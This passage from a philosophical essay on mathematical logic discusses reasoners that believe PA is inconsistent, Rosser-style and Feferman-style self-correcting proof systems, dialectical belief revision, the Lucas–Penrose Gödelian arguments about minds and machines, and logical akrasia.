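So far, the reasoner has believed only that a proof of ¬P exists. If we give it an actual PA proof of ¬P, with code n, its belief in P does not stop it from deriving ¬P. It checks the proof and derives Prf(n, ¬P) by calculation. By explicit reflection, PA proves Prf(n, ¬P) → ¬P, and T proves this too because it includes PA. The reasoner therefore derives ¬P and now believes both P and ¬P. This means T is inconsistent, and so is PA, since T is consistent if PA is.

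Explicit reflection covers each ordinary number separately, but it doesn't establish the general claim that for every x, if x codes a proof of ¬P, then ¬P. In M, this claim is false whenever P is a theorem of T, because some nonstandard element satisfies "x codes a proof of ¬P" although P is true. T refutes the claim for the same reason. So the reasoner accepts the conclusion of every proof it could be shown, but denies that all proofs have true conclusions.

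Explicit reflection also holds for T's own proofs. For each n, T proves that if n codes a T proof of P, then P. A reasoner can therefore keep using T as usual while believing that T proves 0 = 1.

The reasoner doesn't need to see the proof if it knows a limit on the proof's size. Suppose a reliable source reports that PA has a proof of ¬P with a code below some number N. For each number below N, PA proves that if that number codes a proof of ¬P, then ¬P. There are only finitely many such numbers, so PA also proves that if any of them codes a proof of ¬P, then ¬P, and the reasoner can conclude ¬P. A limit on the axioms also works because, as Artemov notes in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), PA proves the reflection principle for any finite part of itself. If the source reports that the proof uses only the first thousand axioms of PA, the reasoner can conclude ¬P however long the proof is.

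In practice, news of a proof nearly always comes with such a limit. A written proof fits into a book or a computer's memory, which puts an upper bound on its code. The reasoner can ignore a claim that a proof exists only if the claim comes with no information about the proof's size or axioms.

In 2011, Edward Nelson announced that PA is inconsistent. A reasoner using T would already have agreed with his conclusion. But if PA is consistent, T also proves, for any particular text he might produce, that it isn't a PA proof of 0 = 1, so the reasoner would still have had to check his argument. *How Might PA be Inconsistent?* (2011) recounts that the argument had a major flaw and that Nelson withdrew the claim.

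### Is T wrong, or is it about other numbers?

Solovay calls the sentence "PA is not consistent" false. Raatikainen (2006), in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, calls it "(presumably) false". Both judgments depend on PA being consistent, which PA cannot prove, by the second incompleteness theorem. But even someone who is sure that PA is consistent might say that T isn't wrong, because T correctly describes M.

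*The absoluteness of consistency* answers this by examining what Con means in M. The formula Prf(X, 0 = 1) is true there, but X doesn't code any proof. If we take T to be about M, its added axiom no longer means that PA is inconsistent. The post adds that a sentence isn't true just because it can be interpreted as saying something true. Someone who miscalculates and claims that 13 × 154 = 2004 is wrong, even though the same symbols appear in some consistent theory.

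I think this is right, but comparing ¬Con(PA) with 13 × 154 = 2004 makes the problem look easier than it is. PA refutes the equation by calculation. If PA is consistent, it doesn't refute ¬Con(PA), so someone who calls T false needs more than PA's axioms.

A defender of T can therefore ask what "false" means here, and why the inconsistency of PA, which is a theorem of T, must also be backed by an actual string of symbols that proves 1 + 1 = 3. One reply is that the code of such a proof would be an integer satisfying certain equations, and that such an integer either exists or doesn't, whatever axioms we choose. This is a mild form of Platonism, the view that mathematical facts don't depend on our theories. The reply assumes that "integer" has a definite meaning, but it makes no claim about infinite sets.

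The usual way to give it one is to appeal to the standard model, which contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else. The difficulty is the phrase "and nothing else", because no formula of arithmetic picks out the ordinary numbers inside M. If a formula S(x) did, it would be true of 0, and true of x′ whenever it was true of x. It would then be true of everything in M, by PA's induction axiom for S(x), including X, which is not an ordinary number. In the online dialogue *Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 6* (2019), the mathematician John Baez says he wants to prove theorems showing that one person's standard model may be nonstandard for someone else.

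An earlier part of the dialogue, *Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 5* (2019), contains a good reply. We need some intuition about natural numbers to understand what a formula or a proof is, so it would be strange if those ideas were clear but "natural number" were not. Someone who says PA is a definite theory but the ordinary numbers are indefinite has to explain which strings of symbols count as PA's proofs.

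Second-order logic gives a more formal answer. PA has an induction axiom for each formula, but second-order induction applies to every set of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it. The ordinary numbers form a set within M that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so second-order induction would put X in that set. But X isn't an ordinary number, so M doesn't satisfy the second-order axioms. Only the ordinary numbers satisfy them, apart from changes of name. Yudkowsky's *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* argues that this is why we need second-order logic to define the numbers.

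The objection is that we now have to know what "every set" means. Yan Sheng takes up a question from Baez: set theory proves that the second-order axioms describe a unique structure, but if set theory is consistent, it also has nonstandard models. What looks like the standard model inside one of these might contain nonstandard numbers, and it is hard to see how anyone inside could tell.

This objection doesn't help defend T. The usual axioms of set theory prove Con(PA), so ¬Con(PA) is false of the numbers in every model of set theory, including the strange ones. The objection would help defend a theory that added "set theory is inconsistent" to set theory.

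Second-order logic also gives limited help to a reasoner that relies on checkable proofs, because no set of machine-checkable rules captures everything that follows from the second-order axioms. With the usual rules, second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA), so a reasoner that adopts it will reject T. But if second-order arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so we can add a denial of it as before.

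Artemov would describe the disagreement differently, because he identifies consistency with the series of claims about 0, 1, 2 and so on, not with Con(PA). T proves every claim in this series, and all of them are true in M, so in his sense ¬Con(PA) doesn't mean that PA is inconsistent. But the same reasoning would apply to every general statement in arithmetic. In M, "0 + x = x for every x" also covers X, yet we normally take it to be a statement about the natural numbers.

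Treating all models as equally good would also have strange results for computer programs. Yan Sheng reports a theorem by the logician Joel David Hamkins that a single program can compute any function from the natural numbers to the natural numbers, on the ordinary numbers, if it is run in the right model of PA. If no model were privileged, there would be no fact about what this program does when we run it.

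A reasoner using T has a more immediate reason to distinguish ordinary numbers from nonstandard ones. It avoids concluding 0 = 1 only because X doesn't give it a proof it can check and use. If X did, PA would prove 0 = 1 and the reasoner would have to accept it. So if PA is consistent, the reasoner's added axiom is false when "proof" means the same thing there as it does when the reasoner checks its own work.

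## Can a reasoner be built to reject proofs that contradict what it has already proved?

We can easily program a machine to reject a proof. It checks each line, compares the conclusion with a list of protected beliefs, and prints "mistake" if they conflict. Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Read the Sequences) describes a mind that assents to an argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind with a little gray man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is. So for any argument, including a mathematical proof, some possible mind rejects it.

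It is trivially true that a "universally compelling" argument only has to convince sane minds if "sane" just means "accepts arguments like this one". It is more informative to call a mind sane if it tends to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. A mind that never used modus ponens would do badly by that standard, but a mind that reasoned normally except to protect one belief might do almost as well as we do.

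A machine that protects a belief P by refusing to print ¬P must also refuse "¬P and 0 = 0" and infinitely many other sentences that imply ¬P. Otherwise, it has to stop drawing conclusions.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is about a reasoner that stops short of a conclusion. The Tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It doesn't accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks for D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the same thing happens. Months later he has written down more than a thousand premises. None of them helps, because the Tortoise would still have to infer Z from the premises it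 has accepted.

The Tortoise never contradicts itself, because it doesn't claim that Z is false. A reasoner that had proved P could likewise accept every line of a proof of ¬P except the last.

### Why not accept both?

Suppose the reasoner instead accepts ¬P and keeps P. From P it can infer "P or 0 = 1". Since ¬P rules out P, the reasoner can then infer 0 = 1. The same steps work for any other sentence, so the reasoner can prove everything.

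Explosion is the principle that a contradiction implies everything, and a logic without it is called paraconsistent. Intuitionist logic doesn't help, because it is explosive too, as Priest, Tanaka and Weber (2026) point out in *Paraconsistent Logic*. One way to block explosion is to drop disjunctive syllogism, the step from "P or Q" and ¬P to Q. An earlier edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits the argument for explosion to William of Soissons in the twelfth century and this way of blocking it to the Cologne School in the late fifteenth. Losing the rule is a serious drawback. A reasoner that knows a number is even or odd, and that it isn't even, can no longer use the rule to conclude that it is odd. A paraconsistent reasoner that has proved P also doesn't treat a proof of ¬P as a mistake, but accepts it and believes both.

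### Rosser's rule

To keep classical logic, the reasoner has to choose between the two proofs. Albert Visser's *Peano's Smart Children* (1989) studies systems that do this automatically by counting only the proofs of PA that pass a test. Every proof has a code number, and we call one proof earlier than another if its code is smaller.

The crudest test rejects only proofs that end in one particular falsehood, 0 ≠ 0. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) attributes this test to Andrzej Mostowski. PA trivially proves that a system using this test never accepts 0 ≠ 0. But if PA is inconsistent, the system accepts every other sentence, including 0 = 1.

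Rosser's test is more general. A proof of P counts only if there is no earlier proof of ¬P. PA can prove that 0 = 1 never passes this test:

1. PA proves 0 ≠ 1, because zero is not a successor. Let k be the code of one such proof. PA can verify by calculation that k codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1.
2. Suppose x codes a proof of 0 = 1. Then x is not k, because the two proofs have different last lines.
3. If x is larger than k, there is an earlier proof of 0 ≠ 1, so x doesn't count.
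4. If x is smaller than k, it is one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1. If PA is consistent, none of these codes a proof of 0 = 1, and PA can verify this for each of them by calculation.
5. So no proof of 0 = 1 counts.

If PA is inconsistent, it proves line 5 anyway, since it proves everything. The argument needs the finite check in line 4. Con(PA) makes the same claim about all numbers, with no k at which we can stop checking, so PA can prove that Rosser's system never accepts 0 = 1 without proving Con(PA). For the same reason, the result shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts PA. As Oberhoff observes, every theory, even an inconsistent one, is "consistent" by Rosser's definition.

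Kurahashi states the result for any sentence that PA refutes. If PA proves P, it also proves ¬¬P, so by this result it proves that no proof of ¬P counts. A reasoner using Rosser's system therefore comes close to what we asked for, because once it has proved P, it can prove that it will reject any proof of ¬P, without having seen one.

The rule has a small gap because it compares a proof of ¬P with earlier proofs of ¬¬P, not with earlier proofs of P. If PA were inconsistent, proofs might arrive in the order P, ¬P, ¬¬P, and the rule would then accept the proofs of both P and ¬P. Treating ¬¬P as the same sentence as P fixes this. Kurahashi describes a version by Toshiyasu Arai that puts sentences into a standard form before comparing them. PA proves that this version never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

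### Four rules and one list of proofs

Rosser's is only one way to choose between conflicting proofs. Suppose PA is inconsistent, and that four of its proofs arrive in this order: a proof of A, a proof of A → B, a proof of ¬B and a proof of B. Suppose also that only the proof of ¬B uses the axiom with the largest code among all those involved, and that the smaller axioms are consistent with one another. Ignoring PA's other proofs for now, four of the systems that Visser describes give these results:

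| System | When a proof counts | Keeps | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosser | No earlier proof ends in the negation of its conclusion | A, A → B, ¬B | B |
| Kreisel | No two proofs, up to and including this one, end in a sentence and its negation | A, A → B, ¬B | B |
| Bernardi–Montagna | Its conclusion is consistent, by propositional logic, with those already accepted | A, A → B, B | ¬B |
| Feferman | The axioms of PA, up to the largest one it uses, are consistent | A, A → B, B | ¬B |

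Like the Tortoise, Rosser's system accepts A and A → B but not B. It also accepts ¬B, so the three sentences it accepts are inconsistent together, although none is the negation of another. The rule doesn't detect this because it only compares a sentence with its negation.

Georg Kreisel's system makes the same choice here, but once proofs of both ¬B and B have appeared, it rejects every later proof, because each one comes after a contradictory pair.

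Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna's system compares each new conclusion with everything it has already accepted. Once it has accepted A and A → B, it rejects ¬B, because the first two together imply B. The system can carry out this test mechanically, because a truth table can settle whether a finite set of sentences is consistent by the rules of propositional logic. Those rules deal only with words such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".

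Solomon Feferman's system traces a contradiction to an axiom. We can run it as a procedure that at first keeps every proof. When it finds a proof of 0 = 1, it identifies the largest axiom in that proof, strikes out every proof that uses this axiom or a larger one, and skips such proofs from then on. In the example, it keeps all four proofs until B and ¬B yield a proof of 0 = 1. The largest axiom in that proof comes from the proof of ¬B, so the procedure strikes out the proof of ¬B and keeps the other three. Visser calls a proof stable if the procedure never strikes it out.

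These rules settle the conflict by code numbers. None of them finds a faulty step, because PA allows every step in all four proofs. If the proof of ¬B had come first, Bernardi and Montagna's system would have kept it and rejected both A → B and B. Feferman's result depends on how we number the axioms rather than on when the proofs arrive, and the axiom with the largest code needn't be the false one.

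A later paper, *A smart child of Peano's*, describes a system that groups the axioms by the complexity of the formulas to which they apply induction, and accepts a sentence if some consistent group proves it. If a contradiction appears, the system gives up induction for the most complex formulas first. This policy is easier to make sense of than giving up whatever has the largest code, but it still assumes that the simpler axioms are safer.

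### The rules do nothing if PA is consistent

If PA is consistent, its proofs never contradict each other, so none of the four rules ever rejects anything. All four systems therefore have exactly the same theorems as PA.

If PA is consistent, a reasoner that has proved P in PA will therefore never use Rosser's rule to reject a correct proof of ¬P. The rule also does not protect beliefs that the reasoner holds without proof. A reasoner that believes Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would still accept a PA proof that the conjecture is false, because there is no earlier proof of the conjecture to block it.

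PA can prove that if PA is consistent, its self-correcting version accepts everything PA proves. But a consistent PA can't prove this without that assumption. PA proves that the self-correcting version is consistent, meaning that it never accepts 0 = 1. If PA also proved that this version accepts all of PA's theorems, it could conclude that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is Con(PA).

A self-correcting system's proof of its own consistency is less impressive than it sounds. Pianigiani (2025), in *Second incompleteness theorem*, explains Feferman's own view that a formula can pick out exactly the right axioms without properly expressing what it is to be an axiom of PA. Feferman's formula requires that x be an axiom of PA and that the axioms up to x be consistent. If PA is consistent, all of PA's axioms and nothing else satisfy the formula, but it assumes the consistency that we wanted to prove.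 Pianigiani adds that logicians disagree about whether a genuine provability predicate must satisfy Löb's three conditions, so failing one of them isn't enough reason to reject the self-correcting systems.

### Checkable proofs or ordinary logic

Under each of the first three rules, a finite check settles whether a given proof counts. Rosser's rule requires looking through the earlier proofs for one that ends in the negation. Kreisel's requires looking for a contradictory pair, and Bernardi and Montagna's requires repeating the selection from the beginning, using truth tables. "The system accepts P" is therefore a Σ1 sentence under each rule, because it is true exactly when there is a number with a certain checkable property.

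Visser notes that, by a result of Feferman's, PA can't prove that such a system is closed under predicate logic, the ordinary logic of PA, which includes rules for "every" and "some". A system is closed under a logic if it accepts everything that follows by that logic from what it accepts. Suppose that PA is consistent and could prove this about one of the three systems. We could then argue as follows:

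1. PA proves the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, Q, and proves that the system accepts them.
2. Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, and PA can prove this about Q. Since the system is supposed to be closed under logic, PA proves that it accepts every true Σ1 sentence.
3. "The system accepts A" is a Σ1 sentence. So PA proves that if the system accepts A, it also accepts "the system accepts A". This is Formalised checking.
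4. Closure under modus ponens gives Joining: if the system accepts A and A → B, it accepts B.
5. The system also satisfies Checking, so it now meets all three of Löb's conditions. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove that the system never accepts 0 = 1.

But PA does prove that the system never accepts 0 = 1, so PA can't prove that it is closed under predicate logic.

Kurahashi shows that no system using Rosser's rule satisfies both Joining and Formalised checking. Bernardi and Montagna, and later Arai, listed PA's proofs in a suitable order to obtain versions that satisfy Joining. Arai also found versions that satisfy Formalised checking, while David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found some that satisfy neither. These versions all start from the same theorems but number PA's proofs differently.

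Bernardi and Montagna's system, the one in the table, satisfies Joining whatever the order. Suppose it accepts A and A → B. PA then proves B, so a proof of B will eventually appear. The system would reject that proof only if the sentences it had accepted by then implied ¬B. Those sentences would be inconsistent with A and A → B, but the system never accepts an inconsistent set, so it accepts B.

The trouble comes from words such as "every", which propositional logic does not analyze. Suppose PA is inconsistent, and its early proofs include one of "F(x) for every x" and one of ¬F(0). Propositional logic treats these as unrelated sentences, so the system could accept both. It would then have to reject "if F(x) for every x, then F(0)", which is a basic truth of predicate logic.

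We can't repair the system by applying predicate logic to the sentences it accepts. Visser proved, within PA, that doing so yields every theorem of PA. So if PA is inconsistent, a reasoner that starts from Bernardi and Montagna's accepted sentences will derive 0 = 1 unless it refrains from using predicate logic to draw further conclusions from them.

### What Feferman's system gives up

Feferman's system is closed under predicate logic. Suppose it accepts a proof of A that uses axioms up to number 20, and a proof of A → B that uses axioms up to number 50. Since it accepts the second proof, the first 50 axioms must be consistent. The combined proof of B uses no axiom beyond number 50, so the system accepts it too.

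PA also proves that this system never accepts 0 = 1. If the system accepted a proof of 0 = 1, the axioms up to the largest one used in that proof would be inconsistent, so the rule would have rejected the proof.

The drawback is that no finite check of the kind that works for the other systems can show that a proof counts. To confirm that a proof is stable, we would have to know that the first 50 axioms never lead to a contradiction. This is a Π1 claim, so the procedure can conclusively reject a proof but can never confirm that it won't reject one later.

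Feferman's system avoids the argument about closure because Formalised checking fails for it. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) states Feferman's general theorem, which implies that PA proves that the system accepts every true Σ1 sentence. Formalised checking would follow if "Feferman's system accepts A" were equivalent in PA to a Σ1 sentence, but it isn't.

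A reasoner using PA has an advantage over a machine that only runs the search. For each finite set of its own axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent, so PA can prove that any particular proof is stable. Visser describes an odd result of this, which is that someone who knows what PA proves, but not that PA is consistent, can know of each proof that it is stable without knowing that all proofs are stable.

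Relying too heavily on these guarantees would be a mistake. If the first 50 axioms are consistent and include enough arithmetic, they can't prove their own consistency, so PA's proof that they are consistent must use an axiom beyond number 50. Suppose PA turns out to be inconsistent because of axiom 60, and the guarantee uses axiom 70. The procedure will strike out the guarantee, even though the proof it covered remains stable.

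Visser's modified system shows that the consistency test causes the loss of checkability. It works like Bernardi and Montagna's, but requires each new conclusion to be consistent with the accepted ones in predicate logic, not just propositional logic. The system is then closed under predicate logic, but truth tables can't carry out the stronger test, so a finite check can no longer determine which proofs count.

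### What remains if PA is inconsistent?

The four systems differ most in the case for which they were designed, when PA is inconsistent and every sentence has a proof.

Rosser's system still accepts infinitely many sentences. The first proof of any sentence A counts unless ¬A has an earlier one. If ¬A does, its first proof counts unless ¬¬A has an earlier one, and so on. The proofs' code numbers can't keep getting smaller, so the system accepts at least one sentence in the series A, ¬A, ¬¬A, ..., and there are infinitely many sentences to start from. Kreisel's system accepts only finitely many, because it stops at the first contradictory pair.

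Bernardi and Montagna's system accepts exactly one of A and ¬A for every sentence A. It rejects A only if the sentences it has accepted imply ¬A, and then it accepts ¬A when a proof arrives. Deciding every sentence may not be an improvement on PA, which leaves some undecided if it is consistent, because the system's choice between A and ¬A may depend only on which proof came first. The system would decide Goldbach's conjecture, but its answer could change if we numbered the proofs differently.

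Feferman's system keeps the longest consistent initial list of axioms and everything that follows from them. Each time it finds a contradiction, it moves the cut-off to an earlier axiom, so the cut-off can move only finitely many times. If the first contradiction requires axiom 1,000, the reasoner can go on doing ordinary mathematics with the first 999. If a contradiction appears by axiom 10, the reasoner loses nearly everything, including later axioms that played no part in the contradiction.

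Dialectical systems, which Roberto Magari introduced in the 1970s, can avoid that last loss. They revise a list of provisional beliefs in a fixed order of priority. As Andrews and San Mauro (2025) describe in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, the system adds the next belief on the list at each stage and draws more consequences. When it finds a contradiction, it looks for the shortest initial part of the list that produces the contradiction. It drops the last belief in that part, then tries the later beliefs again one at a time.

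Suppose belief 5 contradicts belief 3, and there are no other conflicts. A system that followed Feferman's rule would keep only the first four beliefs. A dialectical system drops belief 5 but keeps belief 6 and those after it. A dropped belief can also return if the system later drops the belief it conflicted with.

Andrews and San Mauro present these systems as models of mathematicians and of automated agents. If the beliefs stabilize, those that remain are closed under the system's logic. But the system cannot certify at any finite stage that its current beliefs are consistent, for the same reason that no finite search can establish Con(PA). Some versions can also replace a belief when they find a counterexample. For instance, the number 2 refutes "all primes are odd", so the system adopts "all primes greater than 2 are odd". Andrews and San Mauro proved that a system that can both drop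 and replace beliefs can reach sets of beliefs that no system limited to replacement can. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) makes more cautious claims about what such results show about real mathematicians, since it mainly studies what the systems can compute.

Dialectical systems also let a reasoner protect a belief that it hasn't proved. Andrews and San Mauro let the system accept a belief from outside as true and revise everything else to fit it. Suppose that belief is Goldbach's conjecture, the other beliefs are the axioms of PA, and the conjecture is false. Q can refute it by checking a counterexample. If the list of axioms begins with Q's, which are basic axioms about successors, addition and multiplication, the system will eventually drop one of them to keep the conjecture, and then drop any later axiom that would bring the contradiction back.

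## Can a mind know that it is consistent?

A reasoner that knew it was consistent would not need a rule for choosing between conflicting proofs, because once it had proved P it could dismiss any supposed proof of ¬P from the same beliefs. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human mind does know that it is consistent, and that minds are therefore not machines.

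### Lucas's argument

1. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. We can write these down as axioms and rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. A mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
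4. So the mind can do something that this machine can't, and the two are different.
5. The same argument works against any other machine, so the mind isn't a machine at all.

Lucas compares this to a game. The mechanist, who believes the mind is a machine, moves first by naming a particular machine, and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence to the machine's axioms, or add a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever, but the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Alan Turing had objected that beating one machine isn't the same as beating all machines at once. Lucas replies that he only has to beat the one machine that is meant to be his mind.

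According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, the mind is not a computer, and we could not, even in principle, build a machine with all of our cognitive abilities.

### How does the mind know that G is true?

Hilary Putnam objected to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mind has to know that the system is consistent. The mechanist claims that the system captures the mind's own mathematical reasoning, so the mind would have to know that it is consistent.

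Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, finds an ambiguity in what Lucas says the machine can't do. Gödel's theorem shows that the machine, which Benacerraf calls Maud, can't derive G from its axioms by its rules. Lucas can't derive G that way either. He may have an informal proof of G, but it also needs the assumption that Maud is consistent.

Benacerraf argues more generally that Gödel's theorems rule out only combinations of philosophical claims, and that deciding which claim to give up takes further argument. *The Unprovability of Consistency* identifies another claim in Lucas's combination. Even if I believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent, I can't infer that a particular system is consistent unless I know that it contains exactly those beliefs. A mechanist can deny that anyone knows their own beliefs that completely.

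Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. If we were really inconsistent machines, he argued, we would be willing to say anything, including both halves of a contradiction. Instead, we withdraw one half as soon as we notice the contradiction.

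This only describes how we treat contradictions that we have found. If the shortest proof of 0 = 1 in some system had a trillion lines, a person who reasoned by that system could seem sensible for a lifetime. Lucas accepts that arithmetic might contain a hidden contradiction, as naive set theory did. He answers that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, and that we can resolve to remove any contradiction that appears. But a machine could follow the same policy, and following it wouldn't prove that no contradictions remain.

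Lucas adds that Gödel's second theorem doesn't stop a mind that isn't a machine from asserting its own consistency on informal grounds. This point can't support step 3, because it assumes that the mind isn't a machine, which is the conclusion of the argument.

### Machines that take back conjectures

The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that sometimes adds an unproved statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to its axioms. If this leads to a contradiction, the machine drops the statement and accepts its negation. Such a machine might come to accept its own Gödel sentence.

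Lucas replies that the machine might instead adopt ¬G, which would make it consistent but unsound. If it chooses its conjectures at random, he says, it isn't a convincing imitation of intelligence. If it chooses them by definite rules, we can construct a Gödel sentence for those rules, even if it holds the new axioms only provisionally.

The warning about ¬G is correct, since a machine that adopted ¬Con(PA) might never find a contradiction that made it drop the sentence. But I think Lucas is wrong that Gödel's construction defeats every machine that follows definite rules. A machine could accept every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample. It would eventually drop each false one for good and keep each true one forever, including the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. No consistent formal system can prove every true Π1 sentence.

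This is possible because Gödel's theorem applies to theorems that a machine can list without ever crossing one out. Lucas says in a note that his reply requires the added axioms to form such a list, but the sentences that my machine keeps permanently don't form one.

The disadvantage is that the machine never knows which of its current beliefs it will keep. At any moment, it accepts infinitely many false sentences whose counterexamples it hasn't reached, and it accepts Con(PA) on the same provisional basis. This is not the same as seeing that PA is consistent. But Lucas's trust in arithmetic is also provisional, because he says we would revise our axioms if they produced a contradiction.

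Lucas also rejects machines that respond to a contradiction by discarding the longer proof, or the last axiom in some ordering. He compares them to someone who accepts modus ponens in one argument and refuses it in another just to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. This criticism is fair to Rosser's rule, which can accept A and A → B but reject B. It is less fair to Feferman's, which gives up an axiom permanently. Lucas says we do the same when an axiom leads to a contradiction.

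### Gödel's disjunction and Penrose's argument

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in his 1951 lecture. As Kossak states it, either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind, or some problems are absolutely undecidable. For Gödel, such a problem would be a question about whether certain polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and no proof a human could conceive would settle it.

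To see why, suppose a machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that humans could ever prove, and that all of them are true. The machine's Gödel sentence is true but isn't on the list. Its negation is false, so it isn't on the list either, and humans can neither prove nor disprove the Gödel sentence. This argument doesn't require anyone to know that human reasoning is consistent, or to recognise the sentence. It also doesn't show which of the two alternatives is true, whereas Lucas claims to have established the first.

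The main objection is that human reasoning isn't perfectly consistent, even in mathematics. The logician Martin Davis pointed out that Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Gödel's disjunction therefore has to be about an idealized mathematician who makes no such mistakes, and it is unclear what it implies about real ones. Turing had already said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that Gödel's theorems don't limit the intelligence of machines that aren't expected to be infallible.

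In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose gave a new argument for Lucas's conclusion. Suppose that I am a machine F. I trust my own mathematical methods, so I trust F, and I also trust F′, the system formed by adding to F the assumption that I am F. Because I trust F′, I conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. But I reached this conclusion using only F and the assumption that I am F, so F′ must already prove it. If F′ is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so Penrose concludes that I am not F.

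Putnam replied in 1995 that the program for F might be too long for any human to survey. We would then be unable to prove that F is consistent, but F can't prove this either, so our inability wouldn't distinguish us from F. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the contradiction comes from assuming that I know my own reasoning is sound, not from assuming that I am a machine.

### Schwarz's argument from Löb's theorem

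The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), makes a related objection to Lucas. He doubts that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge and belief at all, and begins with a puzzle called the Knower Paradox. Add to arithmetic a predicate K, where K(A) means "I know A". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence U that is equivalent to ¬K(U), "I do not know U". Now reason as follows:

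1. K(U) → U, because whatever I know is true.
2. K(U) → ¬K(U), from line 1 and the construction of U.
3. ¬K(U), from line 2.
4. U, from line 3 and the construction of U.

I seem to know the axioms of PA and line 1, so I should come to know U by following this proof. But according to line 3, I don't know U. Schwarz thinks the easiest way to avoid this contradiction is to deny that I can learn U from its proof. Lucas's argument depends on a very similar assumption, that I can learn G by following Gödel's reasoning.

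Schwarz's argument about belief doesn't assume that beliefs are true. Suppose that a machine could list all the mathematical sentences I believe and that these sentences are consistent with PA. Let BC(A) be the formula "A follows in PA from sentences I believe". BC satisfies Löb's three conditions, so by Löb's theorem, if BC(A) → A follows from my beliefs, so does A.

For example, I seem to believe that 1 + 1 = 3 doesn't follow from my mathematical beliefs. If that belief is ¬BC(1 + 1 = 3), it implies BC(1 + 1 = 3) → 1 + 1 = 3. By Löb's theorem, 1 + 1 = 3 then follows from my beliefs, so they aren't consistent with PA. The same reasoning applies to 0 = 1, and ¬BC(0 = 1) means that my beliefs are consistent with PA. So a mechanical mind with consistent beliefs apparently can't believe that they are consistent.

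Schwarz thinks minds that aren't machines face the same problem if they are aware of their beliefs. He suggests it is enough if, whenever I believe A, I also believe that I believe A. His proof uses this principle as an extra axiom, so I would also have to accept that it is true of me.

A commenter on the post found a gap in the argument. "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" is a statement about me, not a sentence of arithmetic. Suppose my only mathematical belief is 0 = 0, and I also believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent. Then ¬BC(0 = 1) isn't among my mathematical beliefs, so there is no contradiction. Schwarz agreed in April 2026 that there was a gap, but he still suspects a real paradox.

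The commenter also doubted that anyone could believe ¬BC(0 = 1). A person has only finitely many arithmetical beliefs, so the obvious way to define them in arithmetic is to list their code numbers. If we write out ¬BC(0 = 1) using this list, the resulting sentence has a larger code than any number on the list, so it can't be one of the listed beliefs. A more compact notation might avoid this.

I think it matters whether a mechanical mind can translate "I am consistent" into the corresponding sentence of arithmetic. If it can't, Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from believing that it is consistent. If it learned exactly which machine described its beliefs, it could make the translation. It would then either acquire a new arithmetical belief, which would make the description out of date, or turn out to be inconsistent.

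### Relying on rules that one can't vouch for

We can still ask whether a reasoner should use a system whose consistency it can't prove. *Logical Akrasia* (Andersen, 2024) compares such use to akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment. A reasoner is weakly akratic if it relies on a principle that its theory doesn't endorse, and strongly akratic if its theory rejects the principle. Anyone who uses PA to separate truths from falsehoods relies on its consistency. So they must either stay agnostic about something they rely on or accept a principle that PA can't prove. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom creates the same problem for the new theory.

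By this definition, a reasoner that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) is strongly akratic, because it relies on the consistency of a theory that proves its own inconsistency. It resembles the medical resident in Andersen's example, who works out a dose and then learns that she has been drugged in a way that often causes hidden errors. She decides that her belief about the dose is irrational but keeps it anyway.

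Another of Andersen's characters, Beth, follows a long proof and believes its conclusion, although she knows that people like her often make mistakes in such proofs. Philosophers disagree about whether she can reasonably stay confident in the conclusion while doubting that her evidence supports it. A second check could help Beth, because she doubts whether she followed the rules correctly, but it wouldn't help the reasoner that believes its own axioms are inconsistent.

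Weak akrasia is easier to defend. Andersen points out that it is irrational only if we should never accept such a principle without a proof in our theory, and Gödel's theorem makes that standard impossible to meet. A more plausible standard would require our wider practice of reasoning to justify the principle.

### Entitlement without proof

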